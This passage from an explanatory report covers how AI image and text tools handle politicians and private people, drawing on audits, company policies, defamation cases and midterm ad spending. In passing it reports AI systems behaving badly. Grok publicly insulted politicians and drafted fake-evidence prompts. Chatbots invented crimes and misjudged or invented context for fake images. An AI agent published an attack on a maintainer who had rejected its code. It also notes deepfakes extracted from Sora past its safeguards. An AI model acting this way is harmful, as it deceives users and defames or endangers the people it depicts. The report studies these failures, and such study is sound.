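OpenAI also decides what counts as unsafe, so a misleading picture that its policies allow would count as safe. The political category may not include the fake arrest photo, because OpenAI put fabricated and compromising depictions of real people in a separate group called "Other", along with attempts to defeat the safeguards. Sunburst showed an unsafe picture for 1.64 percent of the prompts in that group, almost five times its rate for political prompts.

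### Names and faces the system knows

A rule about real people works only if the system can detect when a request involves one. The system must be able to draw a person from a name and to recognise that a name or face belongs to someone real. It tends to do both better for people who appear often in its training data, although a company can also add names to a list for it to recognise.

Image systems can usually draw a recognisable cartoon of a president, and their filters can usually identify a fake photo of a president's arrest. Both abilities are less certain with a new challenger. In the Tow Center's protest test, about a month before New York's mayoral election, Grok and Meta AI failed to draw a recognisable Zohran Mamdani. CJR reported that ChatGPT made pictures of all the mayoral candidates.

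A user of Grok could therefore mock Andrew Cuomo, a former governor, more easily than Mamdani, even though Grok refused neither. This protected Mamdani from convincing fakes, but it also prevented his supporters from making flattering pictures of him. Such a gap can look like political bias even if the company treats both parties the same, because users can more easily depict politicians from whichever party has more famous incumbents that year.

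Lists of blocked names have different gaps. Meta AI refused to depict only one of the fifteen people in the Tow Center's test, the singer Taylor Swift, while drawing politicians such as Joe Biden. The most likely explanation is a filter specific to her. A list protects only the people a company thinks to include, and few companies will think of a town councillor. Adding every councillor in the country would also block requests about thousands of other people who share their names.

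*Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (Greene, Norton and Shapiro, 2025) studied how OpenAI's software rewrote prompts about politicians before passing them to DALL·E 3. Only 1 percent of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name. Most of the exceptions involved JD Vance, whom the software described as "a man named Vance", apparently because Vance can also be a first name.

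An official can also appear in a picture without being named in the prompt. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center told Hendrix (2026) about tests in which the team asked for fake evidence of election fraud. The tools often added convincing details unprompted, including government seals and real officials. Checking the prompt for names cannot prevent this; only a check that recognises the official's face in the finished picture could.

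Depictions of a private person, such as a neighbour, usually start with an uploaded photograph. Even without identifying him, the software can detect that the photograph shows a real person, which is enough to apply a rule that protects everyone. For GPT-4o, OpenAI built a classifier that sorted uploads by whether they showed a realistic child, a realistic adult or no realistic person. In a test on almost 4,000 images, it detected 99 percent of the realistic people.

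The classifier was less accurate about age. It identified 97 percent of the children but only 78 percent of the adults, because OpenAI had set it to treat doubtful cases as children. Users could not edit photographs of children when the product launched, so some young-looking adults were probably unable to edit pictures of themselves. OpenAI accepted these errors in order to miss fewer children.

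Software can estimate age and realism from the picture itself, but not whether someone holds office, which depends on an election result that may be more recent than the training data. Rules based on realism or consent are therefore easier to enforce evenly than rules that treat officials differently, although legal tradition gives good reasons for treating them differently. The thinking mode's web search could look up whether a named person is a councillor, but not if the user uploads her photograph without her name.

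### What auditors found in the 2024 campaign

The Center for Countering Digital Hate ran one of the first widely reported audits in early 2024. It put 40 prompts about the US election to each of four tools: ChatGPT Plus, Midjourney, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio. Of the 160 attempts, 41 percent produced election disinformation, according to the technology site Neowin. The results included images of Joe Biden sick in a hospital bed and Donald Trump in a jail cell. The group got misleading pictures of the two men about half the time in a second audit, which tested Midjourney.

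These audits showed that the tools could produce damaging fakes, but each audit used few prompts and tested the tools at only one point in time. The group had also chosen prompts for images that would be harmful if the tools produced them. Greene and his colleagues at Princeton wanted to test more varied prompts over a longer period. They collected headlines from reliable and unreliable news outlets about eight politicians: Biden, Trump, Vance, Kamala Harris, Tim Walz and three other Democrats whom Harris was considering as running mates. A language model turned 200 of the headlines into descriptions of photographs, then rephrased each description, making 400 prompts.

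Researchers sent the same prompts to OpenAI, Stability AI and StarryAI every week from August to November 2024, a total of 7,200 requests to each. OpenAI blocked 17 percent of them, Stability AI blocked 15 percent and StarryAI blocked none.

OpenAI and Stability AI enforced their rules in very different ways, despite these similar rates. OpenAI let most prompts through, but only after removing the politician. For example, a request for Tim Walz on the campaign trail became one for "a Caucasian male politician" in much the same scene. Greene and colleagues concluded that this made the system much less useful for political deepfakes. An audit that counted only refusals would have missed most of the restriction.

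Stability AI blocked almost nothing until late October, about two weeks before the election. Its blocking rate then jumped to 64 percent and stayed high until two weeks after the election. The researchers found no clear change in its published policy. Auditors would have judged the company permissive in mid-October but strict a week later.

During the strict period, Stability AI blocked 96 percent of prompts about the four people on the presidential tickets but only 31.5 percent of prompts about the other four, who included Biden. Some of the prompts about the second group also mentioned someone on a ticket, which may account for part of that 31.5 percent. The filter apparently protected candidates more than Biden, who had withdrawn from the race. This makes sense if the aim is to avoid influencing a vote, but it left the sitting president more exposed to fakes.

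OpenAI's decisions were harder to predict. When it blocked one version of a prompt, it blocked the rephrased version only a quarter of the time, compared with 96 percent at Stability AI. The two companies also rarely agreed on what to block. This inconsistency makes the rules hard to learn, because a cartoonist whose request fails cannot tell whether the idea is forbidden or the wording happened to trigger a filter.

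The study covered only images requested as photographs. StarryAI's tool used a version of an open-source model, but the researchers did not test what people can make by running such models on their own computers. Open-source models often have no safeguards, or ones that are easy to remove. The researchers argued that ordinary users, who produce most misleading political content on social media, are more likely to use simple commercial tools.

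### What later audits found

By October 2025, several companies had loosened their rules, and the Tow Center's protest test reflected this. OpenAI's Sora was the strictest of the six tools and made videos of people only through its consent feature. Google's Gemini had been among the most restrictive in the Tow Center's testing, but after an update that month it made realistic images of Elon Musk, Taylor Swift and politicians.

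Attending a protest is legal and politicians often do it, so the Tow Center's test showed which people a tool would depict, but not whether it would show them committing a crime. The test also relied on ordinary requests. The detection company Reality Defender used more sophisticated techniques and got deepfakes out of Sora within a day of its release, so a determined person might still have succeeded where the test's requests were refused.

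Between February and August 2026, the Brennan Center tested six image generators on familiar false stories about elections, such as claims that workers stuff ballot boxes. It first asked several chatbots to draft a hundred prompts for fake evidence. Norden told Hendrix that most refused because the pictures would be deceptive, but that Grok wrote them. All six generators then produced at least some convincing fakes.

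The team repeated the image tests in October. *Major AI Models Are More Willing than Ever to Create Fake Election Images* (Ahmed and Doyle, 2026) reported that only OpenAI had made real improvements. ChatGPT now answered prompts about election fraud with cartoons, in line with the company's election rule. *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that two companies had become more permissive and the others had changed little. Meta AI made a fake draft of a presidential order on postal voting that it had refused to make in April. Gemini's pictures had become more realistic and had lost their visible watermark but kept an invisible one.

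In the first round, the fast version of ChatGPT was easier to misuse than the slower one, but OpenAI had closed that gap by October. Ahmed also criticised partial refusals, in which a tool makes most of the requested scene but leaves out the incriminating detail. He considered these weak protection because someone can add the detail later. For satire, though, a partial refusal may be better than no picture, provided the tool tells the user what it changed.

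The Brennan Center also asked the chatbots whether its fake images were authentic. Most got it wrong, sometimes even about pictures they had made themselves, and some made up an event and claimed the fake picture showed it. A chatbot's opinion is therefore not a reliable way to check a suspicious photo of an official.

OpenAI did much worse in a different test a week before the midterms. Its new image generator made pictures supporting false claims about midterm candidates in 80 percent of cases, according to *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (2026) by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites and tracks false claims.

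This seems hard to reconcile with the Brennan Center's praise, or with OpenAI's own finding that fewer than 1 percent of its political test prompts led to an unsafe picture. However, the three tests measured different things. OpenAI's cartoon rule covers scenes of election interference, such as ballot tampering, but a false picture that embarrasses a candidate can fall outside it. OpenAI also counted violations of its own policies, whereas NewsGuard counted pictures that supported false claims. If both sets of figures are right, OpenAI protects the voting process much better than it protects candidates.

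### Refusals by language and country

Most of these audits concerned American politics and used English prompts. Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026) covered 31 combinations of language and country in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*. They wrote 280 short descriptions of everyday scenes and roles, such as a living room or an opposition politician, then added a country to each and translated it into a language spoken there.

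In tests in January 2025, DALL·E 3 refused mainly political prompts, and its refusal rate varied widely by place. The rate was 72 percent for China, 66 percent for Taiwan, 52 percent for Ukraine (in Ukrainian) and 50 percent for Russia, but below 17 percent for the English-speaking contexts.

The researchers noted that the affected places were often undemocratic, but Taiwan, a democracy, had the second-highest refusal rate. A filter that treats sensitive geopolitical subjects as risky would fit the figures better. Because the country and the language changed together, we cannot tell from the test which caused the refusals.

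The problem appears to be smaller in newer systems. Google's Imagen refused no prompts when tested in March 2026. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, tested a month later, refused at most 20 percent of prompts in any subject area and showed no major differences between countries. The prompts named no real people, so the results do not show whether any system protects China's president more than Australia's prime minister.

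### Which audits could detect a partisan difference

Image tools can favour a party by refusing jokes about its politicians, or by allowing damaging fakes only of its opponents. To detect this, an auditor needs to make the same request about comparable politicians from each party. None of the audits made enough of these comparisons.

| Audit | What it compared | Could it detect a partisan difference? |
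|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2024 | Tools, using prompts about the election | Hardly, because prompts about Biden and Trump could show different scenes |
| Greene and colleagues, 2024 campaign | Eight politicians, three platforms, 18 weeks | Partly, but each politician had different headlines |
| Tow Center, October 2025 | Fifteen people, six tools, one scene | Only a very large one |
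| Brennan Center, 2026 | Tools and dates, using election scenes and documents | No |
| Urman and colleagues, 2025–26 | Countries and languages, using unnamed people | No |
| OpenAI's political category, 2026 | Versions of its own system | No, because it gave no results by politician or party |

The Tow Center's test came closest to the right design because it put everyone in the same scene. But its fifteen people included business leaders and celebrities, which left few politicians from each party. ChatGPT depicted both Vance and Harris, which is evidence against a blanket ban on depicting one party's politicians. A smaller difference between the parties could easily have been due to chance or to some politicians being more famous than others.

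NewsGuard's test did concern candidates, but an overall rate of 80 percent could hide a difference between parties. If the test included equal numbers of requests for each party, a tool that made every requested fake of one party's candidates and 60 percent of the other's would also score 80 percent.

The Princeton study shows how misleading an unmatched comparison can be. Only three prompts failed every week on one of the platforms, and all three concerned Democrats. One described Harris staging a coup against Biden, another involved Senator Mark Kelly and posts about drugs and sex, and the third accused Governor Josh Shapiro of covering up sexual harassment. A Republican might conclude that the platforms were protecting Democrats from criticism.

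But six of the eight politicians in the study were Democrats, so three prompts picked at random would all have concerned Democrats about 42 percent of the time. The prompts also contained words that a filter might catch regardless of the subject. The obvious next step is to send the same accusations with Republican names. The researchers had already used this kind of swap to fill gaps in their sample, putting one politician's name into another's headline, but only within the same party.

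The same study offers some evidence against favouritism at Stability AI. In the last week of October, the company blocked prompts about Walz most often, followed by Trump, Vance and Harris. The two Democrats ranked first and last, with the Republicans between them, which is consistent with the company simply blocking all four names.

Auditors also need to see how the software changed a request. Greene's team could tell that OpenAI had removed Walz from a prompt because the company returned the rewritten text with the picture. While planning their tests, Urman and colleagues discovered that xAI had stopped returning such text for Grok around March 2026. If Grok now draws a stranger in place of a candidate, an outsider cannot tell whether the software removed the name or the model had not learned the face.

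## What text models write about officials, candidates and private people

A text model can write about a person from a name alone, and it usually will, even if it knows little about them. A user can ask a chatbot for a town councillor's biography or home address, an attack on her record, or a comic speech in her voice. Companies have different rules for these requests, but the rules seldom depend on whether she holds office.

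OpenAI's main document on the subject is the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, including honesty, harm minimisation and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Anthropic's counterpart, *Claude's Constitution* (2026), covers the company's general-access models and relies more on judgment than on fixed rules. Both companies also publish rules for users. The current version of Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026) took effect on 12 November. Google, xAI and Meta have mostly published rules for users.

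### Criticism, persuasion and jokes

Under OpenAI's new Model Spec, the company's models should be objective by default, so someone who asks whether the president is lazy should get evidence rather than a verdict. Users can ask for one side of the argument. The model should not choose a side by guessing what the user wants to hear, as 林 reported in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* (2026). OpenAI also said its models do not yet fully follow the Spec.

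Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should similarly keep its own political opinions to itself in general, but argue a position when a user wants it to. Persuasive writing and role-play do not count as lying, because the model is not sincerely asserting what it writes. Under either company's document, a user can get an opinion piece arguing that the president should resign for sleeping at work, or one defending the president.

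The limits on persuasion depend more on the audience than on the person discussed. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec prohibited models from helping with "targeted manipulation of political views", as Mowshowitz noted in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. That rule allows an article for the general public but not messages built to exploit the fears of a particular group of voters. Some companies also restrict campaign messages whatever their content.

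The rules on ridicule are less clear. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits using its products to shame, humiliate or bully individuals and makes no exception for officials. Read literally, this rule would cover a good deal of political satire, as would Google's ban on insults. Anthropic exempts "clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction" from its rule against impersonation, but not from this one. The sensible reading is that Claude may mock how the president does the job, because that is comment, but should not write a page of jokes about a neighbour's naps, because that is bullying. The policy doesn't spell out this distinction, so Claude has to work it out.

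Anthropic's ban on sexually explicit text leaves less room for judgment. It covers any depiction of incest or bestiality, so it rules out the Hustler parody of Jerry Falwell and Jan Böhmermann's poem about President Erdoğan. It therefore blocks some satire that writers have published without being punished, though it protects officials and private people equally.

Grok, which had looser limits, posted vulgar insults about Erdoğan in reply to users on X in July 2025, and a court in Ankara ordered the posts blocked. Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission about Grok's abuse of several politicians, including Prime Minister Donald Tusk. Grok's replies appeared in public under its own name, whereas a user who asks a chatbot for a rude poem decides whether to publish it. This makes it harder for xAI to present Grok as just a writing tool.

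### Speeches and invented quotations

A comic speech in the president's voice is ordinary satire, and most companies allow it if readers can tell it is satire. Google prohibits undisclosed impersonation meant to deceive. Meta's written policy for its downloadable Llama models is stricter. It bars defamatory content and impersonating anyone without consent or a legal right, and it does not mention parody. None of these rules distinguishes officials from private people.

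Besides its general ban on deceptive impersonation, Anthropic prohibits content that falsely appears to come from a real candidate, official, election authority, campaign or news outlet, and it lists fabricated statements and endorsements as examples. The rule applies all year. It protects a senator more explicitly than a singer, while the law usually does the opposite. But it protects citizens at least as much as the senator, because a forged statement by an official misleads them about what the government is doing.

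Writing a speech for an official is wrong when it will be falsely attributed to her. A councillor's assistant can ask Claude to draft the councillor's speech on the budget, because the councillor will read it, change it and deliver it as her own. An opponent might send an identical request in order to circulate the speech as a leaked draft, which would be forgery.

Invented quotations are riskier than invented speeches because a three-page speech has room for exaggeration that shows it is fictional, whereas one dull sentence about a planning application could easily be real. Companies have relied heavily on disclaimers to deal with invented claims. In August 2025 Reuters reported on internal Meta guidelines that let the company's chatbot write an article falsely claiming that a living British royal had a sexually transmitted infection, provided it added that the claim was untrue. That disclaimer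 would have satisfied a rule about honesty towards the user, but it would have done little to protect the royal once someone copied the article without it.

### Office numbers and home addresses

Whether a model may give out a personal detail depends partly on the person's status and partly on the detail. Under earlier versions of the Model Spec, a model could give out a public official's office phone number but not their personal number. Public-records law has made the same distinction. The Texas Attorney General reasoned that officials have little expectation of privacy in a work number, and that the public has a greater interest in that number than in a home number. The distinction does not apply to private people, who have no official number.

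In the October 2026 Spec, the highest-ranking rules, which neither users nor developers can override, put more emphasis than before on not exposing private personal information, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, disliked the change because it came with less emphasis on preventing physical harm. Keeping people's home addresses private serves both aims, since it also helps protect them from physical harm.

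In June 2025 a gunman killed Melissa Hortman, a Minnesota state legislator, and her husband at their home. Investigators found notebooks in which the suspect had listed websites that sell people's addresses. A councillor's address may appear on a public filing, but a chatbot that finds it in seconds still makes her easier to reach. Holding office is a reason to let people telephone her at the town hall, but it gives them no claim to know where her family lives.

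Anthropic bans seeking anyone's non-public contact details without permission and compiling dossiers on people to harass or harm them (doxxing). The surveillance section that contains the dossier rule allows for journalism, so a reporter can ask Claude to collect a senator's votes, donors and property declarations, which all bear on how she uses her power. A similar file on a neighbour would be hard to justify unless the neighbour was involved in something that mattered to the public.

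A model that is barred from revealing sensitive personal data can still be allowed to process it. The February 2025 Spec let OpenAI's models transform such data when the user had supplied it, for example by translating a letter that contained an address. Refusing would not have protected anyone, because the user already had the address.

### How a model comes to invent a crime

A language model writes by repeatedly predicting what text should come next. When its training data includes thousands of articles about a senator, its predictions about that senator are more likely to be accurate. There may be no articles about a private person, but the model was trained on many other people's biographies and can still write one that sounds right.

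In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) estimate how often models get birthdays wrong. A model can't work out a stranger's birthday from general knowledge, so it has to have learned it. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong. They also blame the tests that developers use to compare models. Most give a point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong one or for "I don't know", so a model with a one-in-ten chance of being right scores better on average by guessing.

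Text models may be more likely to invent facts about slightly known people than about completely unknown ones. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced the internal workings of one of Anthropic's models and found a mechanism that makes it decline by default to answer questions about a person. A familiar name switches that mechanism off. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model treated his name as familiar and named a paper he had not written. If other models work similarly, the people most at risk are those whose names are familiar to a model that has little information about their lives, such as councillors, radio hosts and local activists.

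Models also mix up the roles of people in the same story. Brian Hood, the mayor of a rural district in Australia, had helped expose a bribery scandal years before he took office. In 2023 he found that ChatGPT falsely described him as a culprit who had gone to prison. News reports had mentioned his name alongside the crime.

OpenAI eventually dealt with Hood's case by blocking his name. By late 2024, ChatGPT broke off with an error message when it was about to write "Brian Hood". The block stopped the false story, but it also kept the model from discussing anything he had done as mayor and affected everyone else called Brian Hood. A name filter is a tolerable emergency measure for a private person, but for a sitting official it blocks criticism as well as the error.

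A model with a search engine has less need to guess, but it can still mistake one person for another. James Keene, a former FBI operative, is suing Google over the AI Overviews that appear above its search results. They allegedly stated that he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women, and cited Wikipedia, which according to his complaint contained no such claim. Keene's story became the television series *Black Bird*, in which he enters a prison to win the confidence of Larry Hall, a suspected serial killer. Hall is serving life in Butner, North Carolina, where one of the Overviews placed Keene. The software had apparently found Keene's story but attributed Hall's sentence to him.

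### What happened to the people concerned

The best-known disputes involve people with very different amounts of power:

| Person | Position | Alleged false statement | Outcome by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marsha Blackburn | US senator, then also a candidate for governor | Google's Gemma invented a sexual misconduct allegation | Google withdrew Gemma from a public website within days |
| Robby Starbuck | Conservative activist | Meta AI placed him at the 2021 Capitol riot; Google's models accused him of sexual crimes | Meta settled; the Google case continues |
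| Mark Walters | Radio host | ChatGPT said a lawsuit accused him of embezzlement | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| James Keene | Author and former FBI operative | Google said he was a convicted murderer | Part of the case continues |
| Arve Hjalmar Holmen | Private person in Norway | ChatGPT said he had killed two of his sons | ChatGPT stopped repeating the claim after it began searching the web; he complained to the regulator |

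Blackburn is widely written about, so her case does not fit the idea that models invent things mainly about obscure people. A user asked Gemma, a small model intended for developers, whether anyone had accused her of rape. Gemma answered with an invented episode from a 1987 election campaign, though she first ran for the state senate in 1998, and supplied links that did not support it. A leading question can produce a false accusation against anyone, because the model tends to continue in the direction the user has set.

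Her status mattered more afterwards, when she complained. She wrote to Google's chief executive on 30 October 2025, and within days the company had removed Gemma from AI Studio, the website where people could ask it questions, though developers could still use the model. Keene first saw the false statements about himself in May 2025 and says he told Google they were wrong. His amended complaint alleges that they continued until at least late September 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026). The comparison isn't quite fair to Google, because withdrawing a minor developer tool is much easier than fixing a feature of Google Search. Still, the two cases clearly illustrate Justice Powell's point that officials have better means of reply than private people. Blackburn also called the answer part of a pattern of bias against conservatives, but a single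 false answer cannot establish a pattern.

Walters's case tested whether an invented accusation is defamation at all. In 2023 Frederick Riehl, the editor of a gun news site, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that the suit accused Walters of stealing from the group, though he had nothing to do with the suit. Riehl soon found that the claim was false and never published it.

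The Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI on three separate grounds. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because he had seen warnings about ChatGPT's limits and had other information about the lawsuit. Walters, whom she treated as a public figure, had not shown that OpenAI acted with actual malice or even negligence, since the company had worked to reduce such errors and warned users about them. She also found that Walters had suffered no loss.

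A private person could win a case like the one Walters lost. Suppose an employer asks a chatbot about the neighbour, believes an invented conviction and withdraws a job offer. The neighbour has suffered a loss and need not prove actual malice. The employer, unlike Riehl, had no other source that contradicted the answer. The neighbour would still have to prove that the company was careless, which is difficult if every company's models make the same kind of mistake. The neighbour would also have to find out what the chatbot had written, which a rejected applicant may never do.

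Starbuck has to meet the actual malice standard because he is widely known for campaigning against corporate diversity programmes. Meta settled with him in August 2025 and took him on as an adviser on political bias in its AI. Google contested his suit and lost a bid to end it in July 2026, as Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reported. That ruling lets the case continue but does not establish that Google defamed him.

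It is hard to say whose state of mind counts, since a model has no intentions that a court could examine in the usual way. Starbuck's lawyers have tried to use the chatbot's own statements about Google as evidence of malice, a theory that Calvert (2026), in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*, presents as "sensational". The theory seems weak, because a model that can invent a crime can also invent a plot by its maker, especially when the user's questions suggest one. The better argument is that a company has notice once it receives a detailed complaint, and cannot claim ignorance if it keeps publishing the same accusation. Keene's amended complaint, which lists the repetitions by date, seems designed to make that argument.

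Holmen relied instead on European data protection law, which does not require proof of malice. He asked ChatGPT who he was, and it described him as a convicted child murderer. It correctly gave his home town and the number and sex of his children, so the story would have seemed credible to someone who knew him slightly. In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's data protection authority on his behalf. The law requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and noyb argued that warning users about possible mistakes does not satisfy that duty. The law protects senators too, but it is particularly useful to private people, who can complain to a regulator without paying for a lawsuit or proving a loss.

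### When text works as evidence

There are good reasons to let models write about real people more freely than they draw them. Readers know that somebody wrote a text and can ask who, whereas a realistic picture can seem like evidence in itself. Refusing to write about people also does more harm, because history, journalism and political argument consist largely of statements about named people. People can also write false text about someone without a model's help.

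The first reason does not hold when the text imitates a record. A fake memo in which the councillor tells staff to give a contract to her brother works much like a fake photograph of her taking the money. So does a fake court order, leaked email or page of chat messages. The model supplies the official phrasing, and the user adds a letterhead in a word processor or takes a screenshot. Anthropic's fraud rules prohibit falsifying government documents, whether or not the forgery concerns an election. An image filter would have little to detect, because the picture would show only a sheet of paper.

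It also fails when the publisher lends the text credibility. Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) reports that state media, propaganda offices and commercial firms had used Claude to run fake accounts and fabricated news sites. The company has since gathered its rules against such campaigns into one section that covers both political and commercial deception. These rules depend on how people distribute the text, because an article that is harmless as a classroom exercise becomes deceptive when it is published under an invented reporter's name.

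A chatbot's answer is a third exception, and perhaps the most common. People who ask a factual question want to know what is true, so they don't read the reply as one writer's opinion. The claim about Holmen's supposed crime had no author whose motives a reader could doubt. The stricter standard should apply to the model's own claims in these answers. If it cannot find a reliable source for an alleged crime, it should say so, whether the question is about a senator or a neighbour.

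A model can test requested fiction the same way it tests satirical pictures, by asking whether the joke would be obvious without a label. A diary in which the president ranks the office sofas by comfort passes easily. If the user wants a plausible memo for a novel, the model can invent an official or put the memo inside a scene. It has better reason to refuse a stand-alone document that combines a real councillor's name, today's date and a believable crime.

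False quotations can be published without anyone intending a forgery. In February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a widely used piece of software. The article was about an AI agent that had published an attack on him after he rejected its code. The quotations were ordinary enough that the site published them without suspicion. Shambaugh had a blog and readers who noticed his objection, so the correction came quickly.

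## Company rules that apply only around elections

Most company rules on depicting real people apply all year, but some companies add stricter ones for a fixed period around a vote, known as an election window. Extra caution makes sense then because a fake that appears in the last days of a campaign can mislead voters before anyone has time to correct it. But limits on pictures and jokes can also help one side win, even if the company has no preference.

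### What companies tried in 2024

In March 2024 Midjourney blocked users from making pictures of Joe Biden, then president, and Donald Trump, then his challenger. *AI image-generator Midjourney blocks images of Biden and Trump as election looms* (O'Brien, 2024) describes how Associated Press journalists asked for a picture of the two men shaking hands at a beach. They got a "Banned Prompt Detected" warning, and a second attempt set off an "abuse alert". Until a few days earlier, users had been able to make pictures of Biden eating ice cream.

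David Holz, Midjourney's chief executive, called blocking the two names a temporary measure to make the tool harder to abuse. He told users that he didn't care much about political speech and did not want to spend all his time policing it. The company listed only 11 employees. The Center for Countering Digital Hate had just reported that Midjourney produced election disinformation in 65 percent of test runs, the worst result of the four tools in its audit. Nover concluded in *Midjourney quiets down politics* that the company wanted to avoid deciding which political speech is acceptable. Blocking two names avoids that decision, but it blocks the ice cream picture as well as a fake picture of Trump in jail.

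OpenAI had less to change, because ChatGPT already refused to draw real people year-round. The 250,000 refusals it counted in the month before the vote therefore came from a permanent rule, not an election-only one. OpenAI also barred developers from using its models to build campaigning or lobbying applications, because it did not yet know how well such tools could persuade individuals. Developers also could not build chatbots that posed as candidates.

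Google first restricted Gemini's text answers. By March 2024 the chatbot was responding to questions about the contest between Biden and Trump with "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and suggesting Google Search, according to AllSides' *Google restricts AI chatbot Gemini from answering queries on global elections* (2024). In CNBC's *Google restricts election-related queries for its Gemini chatbot*, a spokesperson attributed the policy to "an abundance of caution". Later that year Google extended the restrictions to image generation in Gemini, explaining that the technology can make mistakes as news breaks. The risk of mistakes is a good reason not to let a chatbot guess where people should vote, but it has little to do with cartoons. Bernard found that Gemini was answering election questions again by June 2026, though standard Google searches on elections still didn't include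 AI answers.

### The rules for 2026

On 20 October 2026, OpenAI announced a rule that requests for images that show election interference or may discourage people from voting produce cartoons instead of realistic images. Someone who asks for a photo of a poll worker stuffing a ballot box gets a drawing, which is much harder to pass off as evidence. OpenAI said the rule allows social commentary, and that its bans on interfering with elections apply to cartoons too. For example, a cartoon that gives the wrong date for the vote is still forbidden.

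The rule does little for candidates, since only OpenAI's year-round rules apply to a realistic picture of the challenger drunk at a party.

OpenAI prohibits "scaled campaign messaging" for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, including images and video, but lets campaigns use its tools for internal briefings, translation and everyday writing. It also refuses to run political ads on its platform. OpenAI does not define "scaled", and Bernard noted that its formal policy was stricter and banned any use for political campaigning, so a volunteer who wants one poster for a town council race cannot easily tell which rule applies.

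Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (April 2026) describes a test with 300 harmful requests, such as ones for election misinformation, and 300 legitimate ones, including requests for campaign content. Claude Opus 4.7 responded appropriately to all 600, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 99.8 percent, or all but one. Refusing to write an honest campaign leaflet would count as an error in this test, whereas the same leaflet could break OpenAI's rules if the campaign sent it to thousands of voters.

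Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 did worse in longer simulated conversations, in which someone built an influence operation step by step with fake personas and invented content. Opus 4.7 responded appropriately 94 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 90 percent of the time. These tests left out the extra instructions and monitoring that Anthropic adds when people use the models. Anthropic also tested whether models could run such an operation by themselves. Its latest models refused nearly every task with safeguards on, but Opus 4.7 and the more powerful Mythos Preview completed more than half with safeguards off.

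Anthropic did not break these results down by party. A perfect score rules out a partisan gap on those 600 prompts, but the failures in the longer conversations could all have favoured one side.

Anthropic also used more than 600 prompts to test whether its models searched the web when people asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 did so 95 percent of the time. A model that relies on old training data may not identify the current candidates correctly, which makes any rule about candidates harder to apply.

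Other companies published less. In September, Google announced that it was adding protections against misleading election images, but did not explain which images they covered or how long they would last (Richardson, 2026, *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections*). Google also offers officials and candidates, like other adults, a tool that finds AI-altered videos of their faces on YouTube so they can request removal (*We’re committed to supporting democratic processes around the world*).

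Meta's election statement did not cover which images Meta AI would generate. xAI had no clear election policy when Bernard compared the companies in June, and he cited a report that its model would readily endorse candidates. A campaign that one company turns away can therefore try another.

### How campaigns used AI in the midterms

In 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, looked for ads made or altered with AI. By May it had found 33, with about $20 million spent on them. By early September it had found 164, with just under $80 million spent, according to its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026). Solender's *The AI attack-ad nightmare is coming true* (2026) gives the group's total up to 11 October as 220 ads and $137 million.

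After the vote, Deck (2026) reported in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* that this spending was more than 3,000 times the 2024 total. All political ad spending had passed $10 billion by late October, according to Dale Leal (2026) in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, so AI ads still made up less than 2 percent of it.

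Republicans used the technology far more than Democrats. In the September count, Republican candidates and their allies were behind 80 percent of the ads, and Democrats and their allies were behind 11 percent. Deck put the Republican share at 90 percent after the election. Bigger budgets do not explain the gap, since Republicans had about 58 percent of the two parties' advertising in Senate races between 28 September and 11 October ($267 million to the Democrats' $196 million), according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026).

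Attitudes may explain more of the difference between the parties. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* cites a survey of campaign consultants in which 20 percent of Republicans and 11 percent of Democrats thought it ethical to make an entire ad with AI and not disclose it. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) credits the White House with setting the tone for Republicans through its own AI posts. Democrats have made AI videos too, including one in which Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman running for governor of New Jersey, boxes Trump (Caldwell, *Campaigns Make Use of AI in Attacks*, 2026).

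The researchers warn that their count is too low. They found ads through news reports, AI disclaimers and their own viewing. These methods probably catch fake speeches more easily than retouched backgrounds. If Democrats mostly used AI for retouching, the real gap between the parties is smaller than it looks.

In the September count, 69 percent of the ads carried no AI disclaimer, and by October the share was over 70 percent, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*. The true share is probably higher, because searching for disclaimers can miss AI-made ads that lack them. No federal law required a disclaimer, and state laws varied.

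The National Republican Senatorial Committee, which works to elect Republican senators, released two of the best-known fakes. In one, posted in October 2025 during a government shutdown, an AI-made Chuck Schumer, the Democrats' leader in the Senate, repeated "Every day gets better for us". Schumer had said those words to a news site, but there was no footage of him saying them. A small label disclosed the use of AI.

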